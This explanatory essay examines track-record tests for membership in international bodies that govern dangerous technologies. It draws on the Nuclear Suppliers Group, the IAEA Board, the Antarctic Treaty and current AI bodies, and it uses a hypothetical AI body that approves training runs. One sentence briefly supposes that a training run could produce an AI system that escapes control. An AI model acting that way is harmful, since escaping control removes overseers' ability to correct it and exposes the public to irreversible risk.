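# Track-record tests for membership in international bodies that decide on powerful technologies

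## What is a track-record test for membership?

A track-record test is a rule that makes membership in an international organisation, or one of the rights that come with membership, depend on past conduct. Under other rules, some organisations admit any state that accepts the founding agreement, while others require applicants to have a certain technology, profess certain principles or be in a certain region. The case for a track-record test is most pressing where a body decides about technologies that could do great and lasting harm, as advanced AI might.

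To illustrate the choices, suppose that governments set up a new body to decide whether AI training runs with dangerous capabilities may proceed (a training run is the long computation that produces an AI model). The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, and this body would belong with the institutions that enforce standards or restrictions. Four fictional states apply for membership.

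Aldany leads the world in AI. Its companies have had several accidents, and Aldany has published an account of each. Bresk is just as advanced but has disclosed nothing, so nobody outside knows how many accidents it has had, if any. Cassia entered the field last year and has trained too few models for anyone to learn much from its conduct. Dunmere is a small state with no AI industry. It will never ask permission for a training run, but if the body approves one that goes badly wrong, the people of Dunmere will bear the consequences.

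### How it differs from other tests

The clearest existing example of a track-record test is used in elections to the Human Rights Council, a United Nations body of 47 states. The resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly's *Human Rights Council* (2006), requires voting governments to take into account each candidate's contribution to the promotion and protection of human rights, along with its voluntary pledges. Voters therefore judge a candidate's record and promises together. The test is weak because the ballot is secret and nobody can check whether a government considered the record.

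A test like this is hard to apply to the four applicants. Suppose Aldany and Bresk have each had eight accidents (an invented number), and Aldany has disclosed all of them and Bresk none. An admissions committee that counts known accidents will prefer Bresk, while one that treats disclosure as good conduct will probably prefer Aldany. Cassia's record is too short for either method. Dunmere has no record with AI, though it may have one with nuclear material or dangerous pathogens, and the committee would have to decide whether that is relevant. The drafters of a track-record test therefore have to decide which conduct counts before a committee can use it.

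A capability test avoids this difficulty because it admits those who hold or can supply the technology, whatever their conduct. Aldany and Bresk pass, Dunmere fails, and Cassia's result depends on how much capability the body requires. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) contains a similar rule. A state that joined after the twelve founders may take part in the decision-making meetings only "during such times as" it conducts substantial research in Antarctica, for instance by setting up a station or sending an expedition. This rule can resemble a track-record test because it depends on what a state has done, but it requires only that the state do research, so a careless expedition would satisfy the wording as well as a careful one.

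A values test admits applicants that profess certain principles or have a certain form of government. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative with 46 member countries and the European Union, requires applicants to adhere to a set of shared AI principles, among other conditions, according to *About our work, partnerships and governance* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. A track record takes years to build, but a government can adopt principles quickly, even if its record is terrible.

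Regional membership depends on location. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which has its own guide on AI governance, is a regional body, and a similar rule would admit or exclude the four applicants according to where they are. Universal membership is open to any state that accepts the founding agreement. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is close to this, since every UN member may take part. The UN itself is formally a little stricter. The Charter of the United Nations requires later applicants to be "peace-loving" and, in the organisation's judgement, able and willing to carry out their obligations. This is a prediction about future behaviour, though it is hard to see what it could be based on other than past behaviour.

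Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, sorted fifteen AI instruments and institutions by how they admit members. They classed four as open to all states, four as gated by values, three as regional, three as clubs and one, the OECD's AI principles, as gated by capability. None of their categories is based on past conduct. This is only weak evidence that track-record tests are rare in AI governance, because a scheme without a category for conduct cannot record them, and the Global Partnership, which they class as gated by values, also asks applicants to demonstrate an active role in responsible AI. Still, the scheme suggests that people who study these bodies do not think first of conduct when they ask who gets in.

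A club, also on that list, is a body whose existing members choose who else may join. The definition covers who decides on an application but not the criteria they use, so a club can apply any of the tests above, or several at once. One example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, an applicant must be a supplier, have its proliferation record reviewed, and be approved by every existing member. Requiring every member's approval is called consensus admission, and it allows a single member to block an applicant. Aldany could therefore meet every written criterion and still be rejected because Bresk, which joined first, dislikes it.

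### The rights that a test can govern

In practice, membership consists of at least five rights, and a body can require a track-record test for some of them and grant the rest without one.

Attending meetings is the least of the rights that come with membership. A state that attends learns what others plan and can prepare for it. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes an arrangement from 1993 under which a country that accepted only part of the group's guidelines could attend meetings without participating fully. The right to speak goes a step further. In the Global Partnership's main working body, business leaders, trade unions and other observers contribute to the discussion but have no part in the decision. The OECD page adds that countries may join meetings while the members are still considering their applications. Staged membership means granting rights in steps like these, for example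 attendance first, then the right to speak and later a vote.

Membership carries higher stakes when it includes a vote, and how much higher depends on the decision rule. In a hypothetical body of 21 members that decides by simple majority, one careless member changes the outcome only when the other twenty split evenly. *The Antarctic Treaty* instead requires approval from every state entitled to take part in the relevant meeting before a measure takes effect, so each of those states has a veto. Whether a careless state with a veto is dangerous depends on what happens when the members cannot agree. If a training run needs the body's approval, such a state can block safe runs but cannot force a dangerous one through. If runs proceed unless the body stops them, it can protect a run that all the others want to prevent. A designer worried about careless members might get more from changing the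 default than from screening applicants, at least as far as voting goes.

Many organisations also have an executive board, a smaller group that runs them between full meetings. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency covers membership and the Board of Governors in separate articles, and the founders of a new body could likewise set a stricter test for the board than for the organisation. The Human Rights Council works roughly like this within the UN. The test applies to the Council's 47 seats, and a state that loses the election keeps its vote in the General Assembly and can follow the Council's work as an observer.

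Membership can also give a state access to sensitive information or technology, and the relevant record is then its record of keeping secrets. Participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group notify one another of exports they have refused, so that no other supplier approves the same sale without first consulting the government that refused it. Members of the invented AI body would need far more sensitive material. To judge a proposed run, they would have to know what the model might be able to do and perhaps how its developers achieved it, and this information could help a state build the model itself. Aldany's habit of publishing everything counts in its favour almost everywhere else, but could count against it here.

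The five rights also depend on each other. For example, the right to speak about a training run is of little use to Dunmere if it may not see the file on that run.

### Entry and staying in

A body can examine a state's conduct when it applies, throughout its membership, or both. The UN Charter sets separate conditions for admission and removal. Founding members joined by signing and ratifying the Charter, and only later applicants have to satisfy the entry test. The conditions for removal are different and more demanding. On the Security Council's recommendation, the General Assembly may suspend a member against which the Council has taken preventive or enforcement action, and may expel one that has persistently violated the Charter's principles.

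The Human Rights Council illustrates this gap. A candidate needs a majority of all the members of the UN General Assembly. Suspension requires gross and systematic violations of human rights and a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If all 193 members vote, winning a seat takes 97 votes and suspending a member takes 129. A state with only 65 supporters could therefore keep a seat it could not have won. This difference can be defended, since removing a sitting member is a graver step than turning down a candidate, and rival blocs might otherwise suspend each other's members without good reason. Still, a body that relies only on a test at entry judges a state once and then largely trusts it.

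The Antarctic rule is different because states that joined later must keep meeting its condition. If one of them ends its research, it loses its claim to a place at the decision-making meetings, and nobody has to prove misconduct. The founders are exempt from this as well. If Aldany and Bresk set up the invented body between them, they would write its test and could easily end up exempt too.

### Whose record?

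So far the record has belonged to the state, and the UN Charter likewise treats states as the members. But states act through governments, which change. Suppose that a new government takes office in Bresk and, within a month, publishes everything its predecessors hid for a decade. Judging Bresk by the state's record would punish the reformers for the secrecy they have just ended. Judging it by the new government's record would mean relying on a month of openness, and the same rule would give every state a clean slate at each change of power, even if its conduct rarely changes when its government does. The Nuclear Suppliers Group refers to "participating governments" instead of member states, but the reason it gives is that no treaty created the group, which doesn't settle whether a state or its government is responsible for past conduct.

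A record can be narrower still, covering mainly one leader or one company. In a country where one leader makes the important decisions, past conduct may reveal much more about that leader than about the next one. With AI, the record may belong to a company. Aldany's accidents happened at a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its time, and Aldany's regulator published the accounts. The company therefore has a poor record on care, while the state has a good record on openness. A body that admits only states has to decide how far to hold the company's record against Aldany, which presumably depends on whether Aldany could have prevented the accidents. If companies can also be members, the body needs a second test, with rules for what happens when a developer merges, moves abroad or loses the staff who made the mistakes.

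### The reason for and the reason against

The best reason for a track-record test is that some decisions are irreversible. A body that can reverse its mistakes can tolerate careless members, because it will notice the damage and correct course. But if a training run produces a system that escapes control, or whose files others copy and spread, it may be too late to correct anything, and the only protection is to have chosen the right decision-makers beforehand. Defenders of the test appeal to comparative moral reliability, which is how likely an actor is, compared with others, to decide rightly when other people's basic interests are at stake. Small differences between members can add up. Suppose three members vote by majority on a dangerous run, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. If they err independently, the body approves the run about 3 per cent of the time. If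 one of them is replaced by a member who errs 40 per cent of the time, the figure rises to about 8 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the argument works only if past conduct is a fair guide to which members are less reliable. If it is, letting careless members vote puts everyone at risk, including people who had no say in admitting them.

One objection to the test is that people exposed to a danger have a claim to be heard, whatever their past. A convicted burglar who lives below a dam has the same stake in its safety as his neighbours, and nobody would ask about his convictions before letting him speak at the hearing. On this view the claim comes from exposure, so past conduct doesn't affect it. Excluded states do raise this objection. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the Nuclear Suppliers Group acknowledges a complaint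 that it imposes requirements on outsiders who had no part in making them. The group replies that its aims have always been non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear cooperation, which addresses its motives but not the outsiders' lack of participation. A body that shuts out those it affects may lack normative legitimacy, the right to make rules for others. It may also lose sociological legitimacy, the widespread belief that it has that right, and with it some of the compliance it depends on. Defenders of the test can offer the excluded a voice without a vote, but that may not satisfy the claim if being heard means having some influence on the decision. The test can also penalise people who aren't responsible for a bad record, since most of the people in Bresk whom an accident would harm had no part in hiding the earlier ones.

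## How do bodies for nuclear and other dangerous technologies choose their members?

India has fared differently in three international bodies, largely because their rules differ. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves seats on its Board of Governors for states with advanced nuclear technology, and India has sat on the board since the agency opened in 1957. The Antarctic Treaty gives later members a vote if they do research in Antarctica, and India gained a vote in 1983, less than a month after joining. The Nuclear Suppliers Group considers conduct, capability and treaty membership, and any participant can block an applicant. India applied in 2016 and had still not been admitted ten years later.

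### The Suppliers Group's five factors

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was created because India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each government decides on its own export licences. But the group changes its guidelines only by consensus, so any participant can block a change.

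The group's account of its rules, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026, lists five factors for participants to consider when a government applies to join. Only one refers to treaties, chiefly the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits all its other parties never to acquire nuclear weapons.

| Factor | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The applicant can supply items on the group's control lists, including items in transit | Capability |
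| It adheres to the guidelines and acts in accordance with them | Conduct, along with a promise |
| It has export controls with a basis in domestic law | Legal and administrative readiness |
| It is a party to the NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an equivalent agreement, and complies with it fully; where appropriate, it accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities | Treaty membership, then conduct |
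| It supports international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction | Conduct or professed values, depending on how members read "supportive" |

Three of the five factors therefore include conduct, but always together with something else. Capability is a separate factor, though participants must interpret it loosely, since Luxembourg, Malta and Iceland are all listed on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* page. Most participants have no self-sufficient nuclear fuel cycle and import much of what they use. Many capable states are outside the group. *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy for States Not Party to the NPT* (Hibbs, 2016) cites one participant's 2011 estimate that 110 countries could supply listed dual-use goods (goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses). More than half of those countries did not belong to the group.

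None of the five is strictly a requirement. The group lists them as factors to consider "among others", and Hibbs points out that it has never required a newcomer to meet all of them, or any particular one. Members can therefore overlook a weakness in an applicant they want, or raise a new objection to one they don't. In practice, most participants have met most or all of the factors.

The group also counts an applicant's earlier adherence to the guidelines in its favour. A government can declare that it will follow them without applying to join, as Israel has done. This falls short of a track-record test because neither the group nor its participants actively verify these declarations, so a state could apply after years of declared adherence with no evidence of what it actually exported. The main scrutiny takes place in the talks that the group usually holds with a candidate before deciding,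 when participants evaluate the candidate's export controls. In some cases, according to Hibbs, a state has carried out undertakings during the talks that were in effect conditions of entry.

The group's early history suggests that members would accept a doubtful record when they wanted a supplier inside. France was a founding participant but stayed out of the NPT until 1992, and in the 1970s it refused to make sales conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities. The other suppliers wanted France in the group partly to bring it closer to the treaty's ban on helping other states to obtain nuclear weapons. They also included the Soviet Union without reservations, although it was an adversary of all the other founders. A few Western European democracies remained in the group even though, during the 1980s, they legally protected firms that had exported sensitive dual-use goods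 without genuine assurances about how the buyers would use them.

China is the clearest example because its record was discussed. When it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, participants worried that it lacked the commitment or the capacity to control its exports, since Chinese entities had supplied listed items and sensitive technology to countries suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. They admitted it anyway. A reasonable argument for doing so is that export controls fail wherever a major supplier is missing, because buyers refused by everyone else can go to that supplier. A careless supplier may therefore do more harm outside the group than inside, where it has at least promised to follow the rules. But membership also gives it a veto over those rules.

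### India's application

In 1992 the group made full-scope safeguards a condition for exporting its most sensitive items to any state that the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. Under full-scope safeguards, the IAEA uses inspections and accounting across all of a country's nuclear activities to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. India had never joined the NPT and would not open its weapons programme to inspectors, so the rule cut it off from most nuclear trade. After India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, participants called an extra meeting to discuss their concern.

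The United States changed course in 2005, when it announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation with India. It then pressed the other suppliers for an exception, which the group granted in September 2008. The waiver lets participants sell listed items to India for civil facilities under IAEA safeguards if the sale meets the group's other conditions. Participants must notify one another when they approve transfers of the most sensitive items.

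The group justified the decision by citing both what India had done and what it had promised. India had taken steps to separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, concluded a safeguards agreement for the civil ones and strengthened its export controls. It had also promised to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and to work towards a treaty on fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs). Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, among the last to hold out, gave way after heavy American lobbying and after India's foreign minister publicly restated the moratorium.

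The waiver allowed trade with India but gave it no say in the rules, which American officials then began trying to secure. Biswas, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, quotes the United States' 2010 pledge to support India's full membership of the Suppliers Group and three similar groups "in a phased manner". The United States also said that it would encourage the groups to change their membership criteria as India moved towards adopting their export controls. This suggests that American officials expected the existing criteria to be a problem. In 2011, a month before the Suppliers Group's annual meeting, they circulated a paper arguing for India's participation.

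India formally applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later. Its members met in Seoul that June, discussed what they called the technical, legal and political aspects of admitting states outside the NPT, and admitted neither country.

China was the most prominent opponent. Its officials argued that the group should agree on a formula for all states outside the NPT before considering individual applicants. This position is principled, but it also serves China's interests as India's rival and Pakistan's main nuclear supplier. According to press reports, other doubters included Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Turkey. The first three had long objected to rewarding a state that had stayed outside the treaty, while Turkey reportedly wanted the group to consider Pakistan's application alongside India's.

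Only a few months earlier, Hibbs had written that no participant had ever used its national interest to obstruct a consensus in favour of a candidate. It isn't clear that China broke this pattern in Seoul, because several other participants were unconvinced and so there was no consensus to obstruct. But other governments could let China take most of the blame, and it is hard to know how many would have held out alone.

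In December 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former chair of the group who now heads the IAEA, circulated draft criteria for states outside the NPT. The draft's nine general commitments included separating civil facilities from military ones, bringing an Additional Protocol into force, refraining from nuclear testing and describing how the applicant would support the test-ban treaty. An applicant would also agree not to block another applicant from outside the NPT. This last commitment responded to a worry Hibbs had raised earlier that year, that India could join first and then veto Pakistan indefinitely.

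Critics in the arms control community objected that India could claim to have met nearly all of these commitments already, so the draft would barely change its behaviour. Pakistan complained that the draft favoured India. The group did not adopt it.

Ten years after the two applications, the group's 2026 account still contains the same five factors and no separate criteria for states outside the NPT. In a statement for that year's NPT review conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) described the revision as an update "to reflect factual outcomes from recent activities". No government has joined since Serbia in 2013. In June 2026, during a visit by India's prime minister, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. Such support isn't enough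 for India to join while even one participant objects.

### Can a good record make up for a refused treaty?

India's supporters base much of their case on its export record. Hibbs, who is cautious about admitting India, says concerns about its attitude to export controls do not arise from sales of listed items to countries seeking nuclear weapons. By contrast, a black-market network operating out of Pakistan supplied nuclear technology to other countries from the mid-1980s until 2003. If the group decided on export records alone, India would have a much stronger claim than Pakistan, and arguably a stronger one than China had in 2004.

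India's record looks worse if it includes imports. Its nuclear explosion in 1974 showed that a state could misuse technology received for peaceful purposes, which is what the group's founders set out to prevent. Hibbs suggests that a history of importing items against the group's guidelines need not disqualify a state, but that exports that help others make weapons of mass destruction would make its case very hard to defend. This distinction fits the group's purpose, since its participants are there as suppliers, but it is also rather generous to India.

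India's record of cooperation is also relevant, because a group that works by consensus has reason to care whether a new member tends to block decisions. For many years India treated multilateral controls on nuclear exports as neocolonialism by rich and powerful countries. Hibbs mentions other cases in which India insisted on special treatment, including its blocking of a world trade agreement in 2014 and the very limited Additional Protocol it concluded with the IAEA, though some of this seems remote from nuclear exports.

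The main objection to India joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group is that it never accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and good conduct does not change that. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation in Washington, gives this as the reason the group has denied membership to both India and Pakistan.

A party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has legal obligations, and it faces consequences under the treaty and its safeguards agreement if other states catch it cheating. A state outside the treaty that merely behaves well can stop without breaking a promise. Its good record is evidence of its intentions, but other states have less to hold it to if those intentions change.

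The other part concerns fairness to the states that have renounced nuclear weapons. Hibbs counts 185 of them among the parties to the treaty, and some objected to the 2008 waiver. All 185 had accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities in return for access to civil technology, and India now had much of the same access while keeping its weapons. Admitting India would also give it a say over the terms on which these states can buy nuclear goods. Some of them might respond by cooperating less or by developing sensitive technology of their own, although Hibbs found little public evidence about how likely this is.

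Defenders of India can reply that joining the NPT proves less than its supporters suggest. The group introduced its controls on dual-use goods in 1992 after discovering that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had pursued a secret weapons programme. Two years later it adopted a principle that suppliers should approve a sale only if they are satisfied that it won't contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever treaties the buyer has joined. Since participants are supposed to look beyond treaty membership when deciding on exports, it seems odd for them to treat it as decisive when choosing members.

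India also cannot meet the treaty requirement without giving up its weapons, because the NPT recognises only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. France had tested by then, so it could join late and keep its arsenal. If the requirement allows no exceptions, India cannot realistically do anything to qualify.

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, sought a compromise between these positions in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *NSG Membership* (2011). He thought that the 2008 waiver had damaged the group's credibility and had failed to commit India to a responsible policy. But he proposed to repair some of the damage by setting fourteen objective criteria for every state outside the NPT, without requiring any of them to join the treaty.

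For five of the fourteen conditions, an applicant would have to promise to accept the main duties that the treaty places on nuclear-weapon states, export listed items only to states under full inspection, share information about certain refused exports, continue to refrain from nuclear testing, and support negotiations to end the production of fissile material for weapons. Another five require it to have certain agreements in place, including an Additional Protocol, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and conventions on nuclear security and terrorism. Two more concern export control laws, one of them for missile technology. Only the remaining two depend directly on behaviour. The applicant must not be in material breach of a safeguards agreement, and it must fully implement the Security Council's binding resolutions on proliferation and terrorism.

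The criteria are objective largely because few depend on past conduct. Anyone can check whether a state has ratified a convention, but judging whether it has been a responsible exporter for thirty years requires intelligence reports, which governments may not share, and some agreement about what "responsible" means. The drawback is that Pakistan could satisfy most of the fourteen criteria with new laws and signatures, despite the black-market network. A checklist would reduce the advantage India would have in a test of export records. This may be part of the reason Pakistan has consistently called for uniform criteria, while India has preferred to be judged on its merits.

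An Indian analyst, Rajiv Nayan, dismissed as unrealistic three of Goldschmidt's conditions for India to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Goldschmidt and Dalton replied in *Conditions on Indian NSG Membership* (2011) that each condition required less than Nayan thought. The first would open new nuclear sites to inspection, but India could continue its weapons work at its existing military sites. The second would have India ratify the test-ban treaty, but its ratification would take effect only once the United States and China had also ratified it. The third was a moratorium on testing, and an Indian envoy had declared in 2010 that his country was committed to one.

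Goldschmidt and Dalton argued that neither India nor the group was obliged to go ahead with India's membership. Their larger point was that India could use its veto to change the group's direction if it didn't share the existing members' basic views. They judged from the comments of some Indian experts that India would probably weaken the group, a prediction that relies more on what Indian commentators had said than on what India had exported. Goldschmidt also conceded that existing members might not meet all fourteen conditions themselves. He still considered it legitimate to demand them of applicants from outside the NPT, because those applicants would be excused from full-scope safeguards.

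Hibbs suggested benchmarks that would come closer to a track-record test. Members might consider whether an applicant had refrained from testing or deploying new nuclear weapons, cooperated with IAEA inspectors, shown restraint in its exports, and prosecuted people who broke its export laws. Prosecution is a good measure because putting a well-connected exporter on trial takes more effort than passing a strict law. Hibbs did not say how long a record should be or how bad a lapse would have to be to disqualify an applicant, and the group would probably have found those questions harder to settle than the list of benchmarks.

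### Board seats for the technologically advanced

Under Article IV of the IAEA's Statute, the agency's Board of Governors and General Conference consider whether a new applicant is able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership. This forward-looking condition is much like the one in the UN Charter. Article VI sets a different rule for membership of the 35-seat Board, which decides what to do when inspectors find a violation.

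Each year the outgoing Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency designates for the next Board the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials" (essentially uranium and thorium). The Statute divides the world into eight regions, and the Board adds the most advanced member from any region not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects members to the remaining seats, which are distributed by region.

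The Board fills some seats by a capability test and the others by election. The definition of "most advanced" does not include safety, honesty or peaceful intent. Under such a rule, Aldany and Bresk would both have permanent places in the hypothetical AI body described earlier, however many accidents Bresk had hidden. India has kept its place on the Board through its nuclear explosion in 1974, its tests in 1998 and more than half a century outside the NPT. Its nuclear programme helps to qualify it for the Board, although it also keeps India out of the Suppliers Group.

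The rule gives seats to the most advanced states, which know the technology. An agency that ignored them would find it hard to inspect their facilities or use their expertise. The regional provision and the elected seats also prevent a few nuclear powers from filling the whole Board. But the Statute doesn't define how to measure advancement, and the Board itself decides who qualifies, so it can weigh other considerations.

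In 1977 the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used its discretion to give Egypt the seat for the African state most advanced in nuclear technology. South Africa had held that seat since the beginning. It was a major uranium producer and technically far ahead of its neighbours, so few people can have believed that Egypt had overtaken it. The governors were responding to apartheid, and many also distrusted South Africa's nuclear plans, with good reason, since it was secretly developing a bomb. South Africa returned to the seat in the 1990s, after it had dismantled its weapons and ended apartheid. Its conduct had decided the case, but because the rules had no provision for excluding a state over its conduct, the governors had to act as though they were comparing technology.

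### Votes for states that do research in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty gives states that join later a vote only if they do substantial research on the continent, which is a test of activity rather than good behaviour. The treaty doesn't specify who decides whether the research is substantial. When Poland applied in 1977, the states that already had a vote, known as consultative parties, set up a procedure for deciding by consensus.

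The consultative parties have not always applied the test strictly. India joined the treaty in August 1983 and gained consultative status that September, after two expeditions but before it had a permanent station. Malaysia was then urging the United Nations to take over the management of Antarctica, arguing that a small group of states had no right to run it. The consultative parties had a strong interest in winning the support of a large developing country. India's research was genuine, but politics probably helped speed the decision.

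Since the treaty's environmental protocol took effect in 1998, applicants have also had to join the protocol before the consultative parties may act on their request. This is the closest the system comes to testing environmental responsibility, but applicants only have to accept the obligations, not show that they have met them in the past. Later members must also continue their research to keep their vote, though none appears to have lost it for letting research lapse.

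The recent disputes concern Canada and Belarus, which have both asked for consultative status. Canada joined the treaty in 1988 and has a long history of polar science, but most of it is in the Arctic, and it has no year-round Antarctic station. Belarus joined in 2006 and has built a station in East Antarctica. The parties did not reach consensus on either request at their 2024 meeting in Kochi, India. By most accounts, Russia and China opposed Canada's request, while Ukraine and several Western governments opposed the request from Belarus, Russia's close ally in the invasion of Ukraine.

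Both sides can cite the text of the Antarctic Treaty. Someone who doubts Canada's claim can ask whether a state without a station does enough research of its own, although the treaty also accepts an expedition. Belarus has a station but is no closer to a vote. Its opponents could object that it helped Russia invade a consultative party. That would be a serious reason in many organisations, but it has nothing to do with the treaty's test of substantial research. The two applications seem to have become bargaining chips for each other.

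### How often conduct decided the outcome

The best evidence comes from India's applications to the three other groups that the United States had promised to help it join. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods) in 2017, and the Australia Group (chemical and biological materials) in 2018. All three work by consensus and expect members to control exports responsibly. India's conduct was much the same throughout, so conduct can't explain why three applications succeeded and one failed.

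Two other differences might explain why the other three groups admitted India but the Suppliers Group did not. Of the four, China belongs only to the Suppliers Group, so it could not block India in the others. And none of the other three depends on a treaty that India had refused to sign. These explanations are difficult to separate, but Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which also resisted India's admission to the Suppliers Group, belong to all three groups that admitted it. They evidently had no general objection to India as a partner in export control, which suggests that their resistance in the Suppliers Group was about the NPT. China's motives are harder to determine.

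Even India's successful applications depended on more than its record. Italy reportedly held up India's entry to the missile group in 2015 over a dispute about two Italian marines, whom India had detained after two fishermen were shot. The dispute had nothing to do with missile exports, but the group decides by consensus, so Italy could use India's application to put pressure on it. India joined the following year, after the marines had gone home.

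In 2004, China joined the Suppliers Group and applied to the missile group, which did not admit it. The United States and others were concerned about Chinese companies' sales of missile technology. The Suppliers Group had similar concerns about nuclear sales but let China in. A poor record can evidently keep an applicant out, but members may admit the applicant anyway if they value its participation enough.

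A state's past behaviour plausibly decided three of the cases described here: South Africa's loss of its board seat, China's failure to enter the missile group and perhaps the resistance to Belarus. In the South African and Belarusian cases, that behaviour was mostly unrelated to the technology or activity that the body oversees. Capability secured India's place on the IAEA Board and helped to bring China into the Suppliers Group. Treaty membership and rivalry between states explain most of the group's deadlock over India and Pakistan. The group has treated these two applicants the same way despite their very different export records, which is hard to explain if records decide admission.

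This count probably understates the influence of conduct. It covers a small number of well-known disputes, which become well known when politics interferes. States with terrible records, such as North Korea, may never apply because they know they would be rejected. The Suppliers Group also keeps its meetings confidential, so outsiders rarely learn whether concerns raised privately about a bad export persuaded a government to wait. Some candidates improved their export controls during the talks before admission, so the prospect of membership had already changed their conduct and the final decision would have looked like a formality.

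## How do international AI bodies choose their members?

Outside the European Union, no international AI body operating in late 2026 can approve or stop a training run. Most of these bodies publish advice, compare testing methods or give governments a place to talk, and their members can ignore the results. A careless member can therefore do much less harm than a careless nuclear supplier with a veto over export rules. This may be one reason the founders rarely made past conduct a condition of membership.

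| Body | Who gets in | Role of past conduct | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | Countries that meet three conditions and have every member's approval | One condition requires a record of activity in responsible AI | Its work programme, policy papers and new members |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | States that sign and ratify its founding agreement | None for the founders | Its own cooperation projects and work on standards |
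| Council of Europe AI convention | Any state, if those already in it agree unanimously | None in writing | Members take on legal duties |
| UN scientific panel | Forty experts appointed by the General Assembly | Personal expertise, not a country's record | Reports that do not prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | Every UN member | None | Nothing binding |
| Network of government AI institutes | Governments that the members accept | None in writing | Joint tests and shared methods |
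| US–China dialogue | The two governments | None | Whatever both accept |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that build frontier models | Applicants must demonstrate a commitment to safety | Joint research and information sharing |

### The Global Partnership's three conditions

The Global Partnership on AI comes closest to a track-record test. It began in 2020 with fifteen members, including the European Union, and partnered with the OECD in July 2024. Countries that want to join must "meet and sustain" three conditions and pay dues of 20,000 euros a year, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

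One condition is adherence to the OECD's recommendation on AI, which contains the shared principles mentioned earlier. Under these principles, governments and developers should respect human rights and democratic values, make AI systems transparent and safe, and hold people accountable for how the systems work. It is easy to check whether a country has adhered, but the recommendation isn't legally binding, so adherence is only a weak promise.

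Applicants must also demonstrate through their record "a proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights", both at home and internationally. The OECD's conditions don't specify what counts as evidence, but a government could plausibly submit a law on automated decisions with examples of its enforcement, the work of a public institute that tests AI models, or its contributions to AI negotiations at the UN. Few governments publish their own errors unless they take them seriously, so the most convincing evidence would probably be an investigation that embarrassed the government itself, such as one into a faulty algorithm that had cut people's welfare payments. Hosting a conference on responsible AI would probably be less convincing because any government can do it.

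The word "proactive" makes this partly a test of activity, like the Antarctic Treaty's requirement of substantial research. A country could pass if its ministers attend every AI summit, even if its police misuse facial recognition. One that has quietly avoided harmful uses of AI might have little to write on the form. Bresk, one of the four fictional applicants, could do well because it could submit a long national strategy and a list of international projects. Its accidents would stay hidden unless another member knew about them.

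The remaining condition is that a country can nominate experts who know enough about AI to inform the partnership's work. This is a light test of capability because it does not require data centres or a frontier developer. Dunmere could pass with one good university department. The partnership has more than 500 specialists from government, industry, universities and civil society.

An interested country first writes to the OECD's staff, who conduct a preliminary examination and may then invite it to complete an application form. Any member can block admission after receiving the form. Because members see the form as the applicant submitted it, they rely heavily on the applicant's own account, though they can also observe how it behaves in any meetings it attends during the process.

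Judging by the membership list, members seem to interpret the conditions generously. All 38 OECD countries belong, and many joined through the 2024 merger without having to apply under these conditions. Saudi Arabia, which isn't an OECD member, also belongs, although human rights organisations have long criticised its government for jailing peaceful critics. Perhaps the existing members gave more weight to its work on AI in international organisations, or wanted a major investor in AI inside the partnership. Either way, they evidently haven't taken "grounded in human rights" to require a good general record on human rights.

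The word "sustain" implies that members must keep meeting the conditions after they join. But the published conditions include no regular review and no penalty for failing to meet them, so a member that repealed its AI laws would presumably remain a member unless another government objected.

The partnership's vague membership conditions are tolerable partly because membership gives little power. The Plenary meets twice a year to discuss policy, endorse papers, approve the work programme and admit members. None of these decisions obliges a government to change its laws or a company to change its models.

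### An organisation founded in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Reuters reported in *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* that ten signatories were African and twelve were Asian. Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba also signed.

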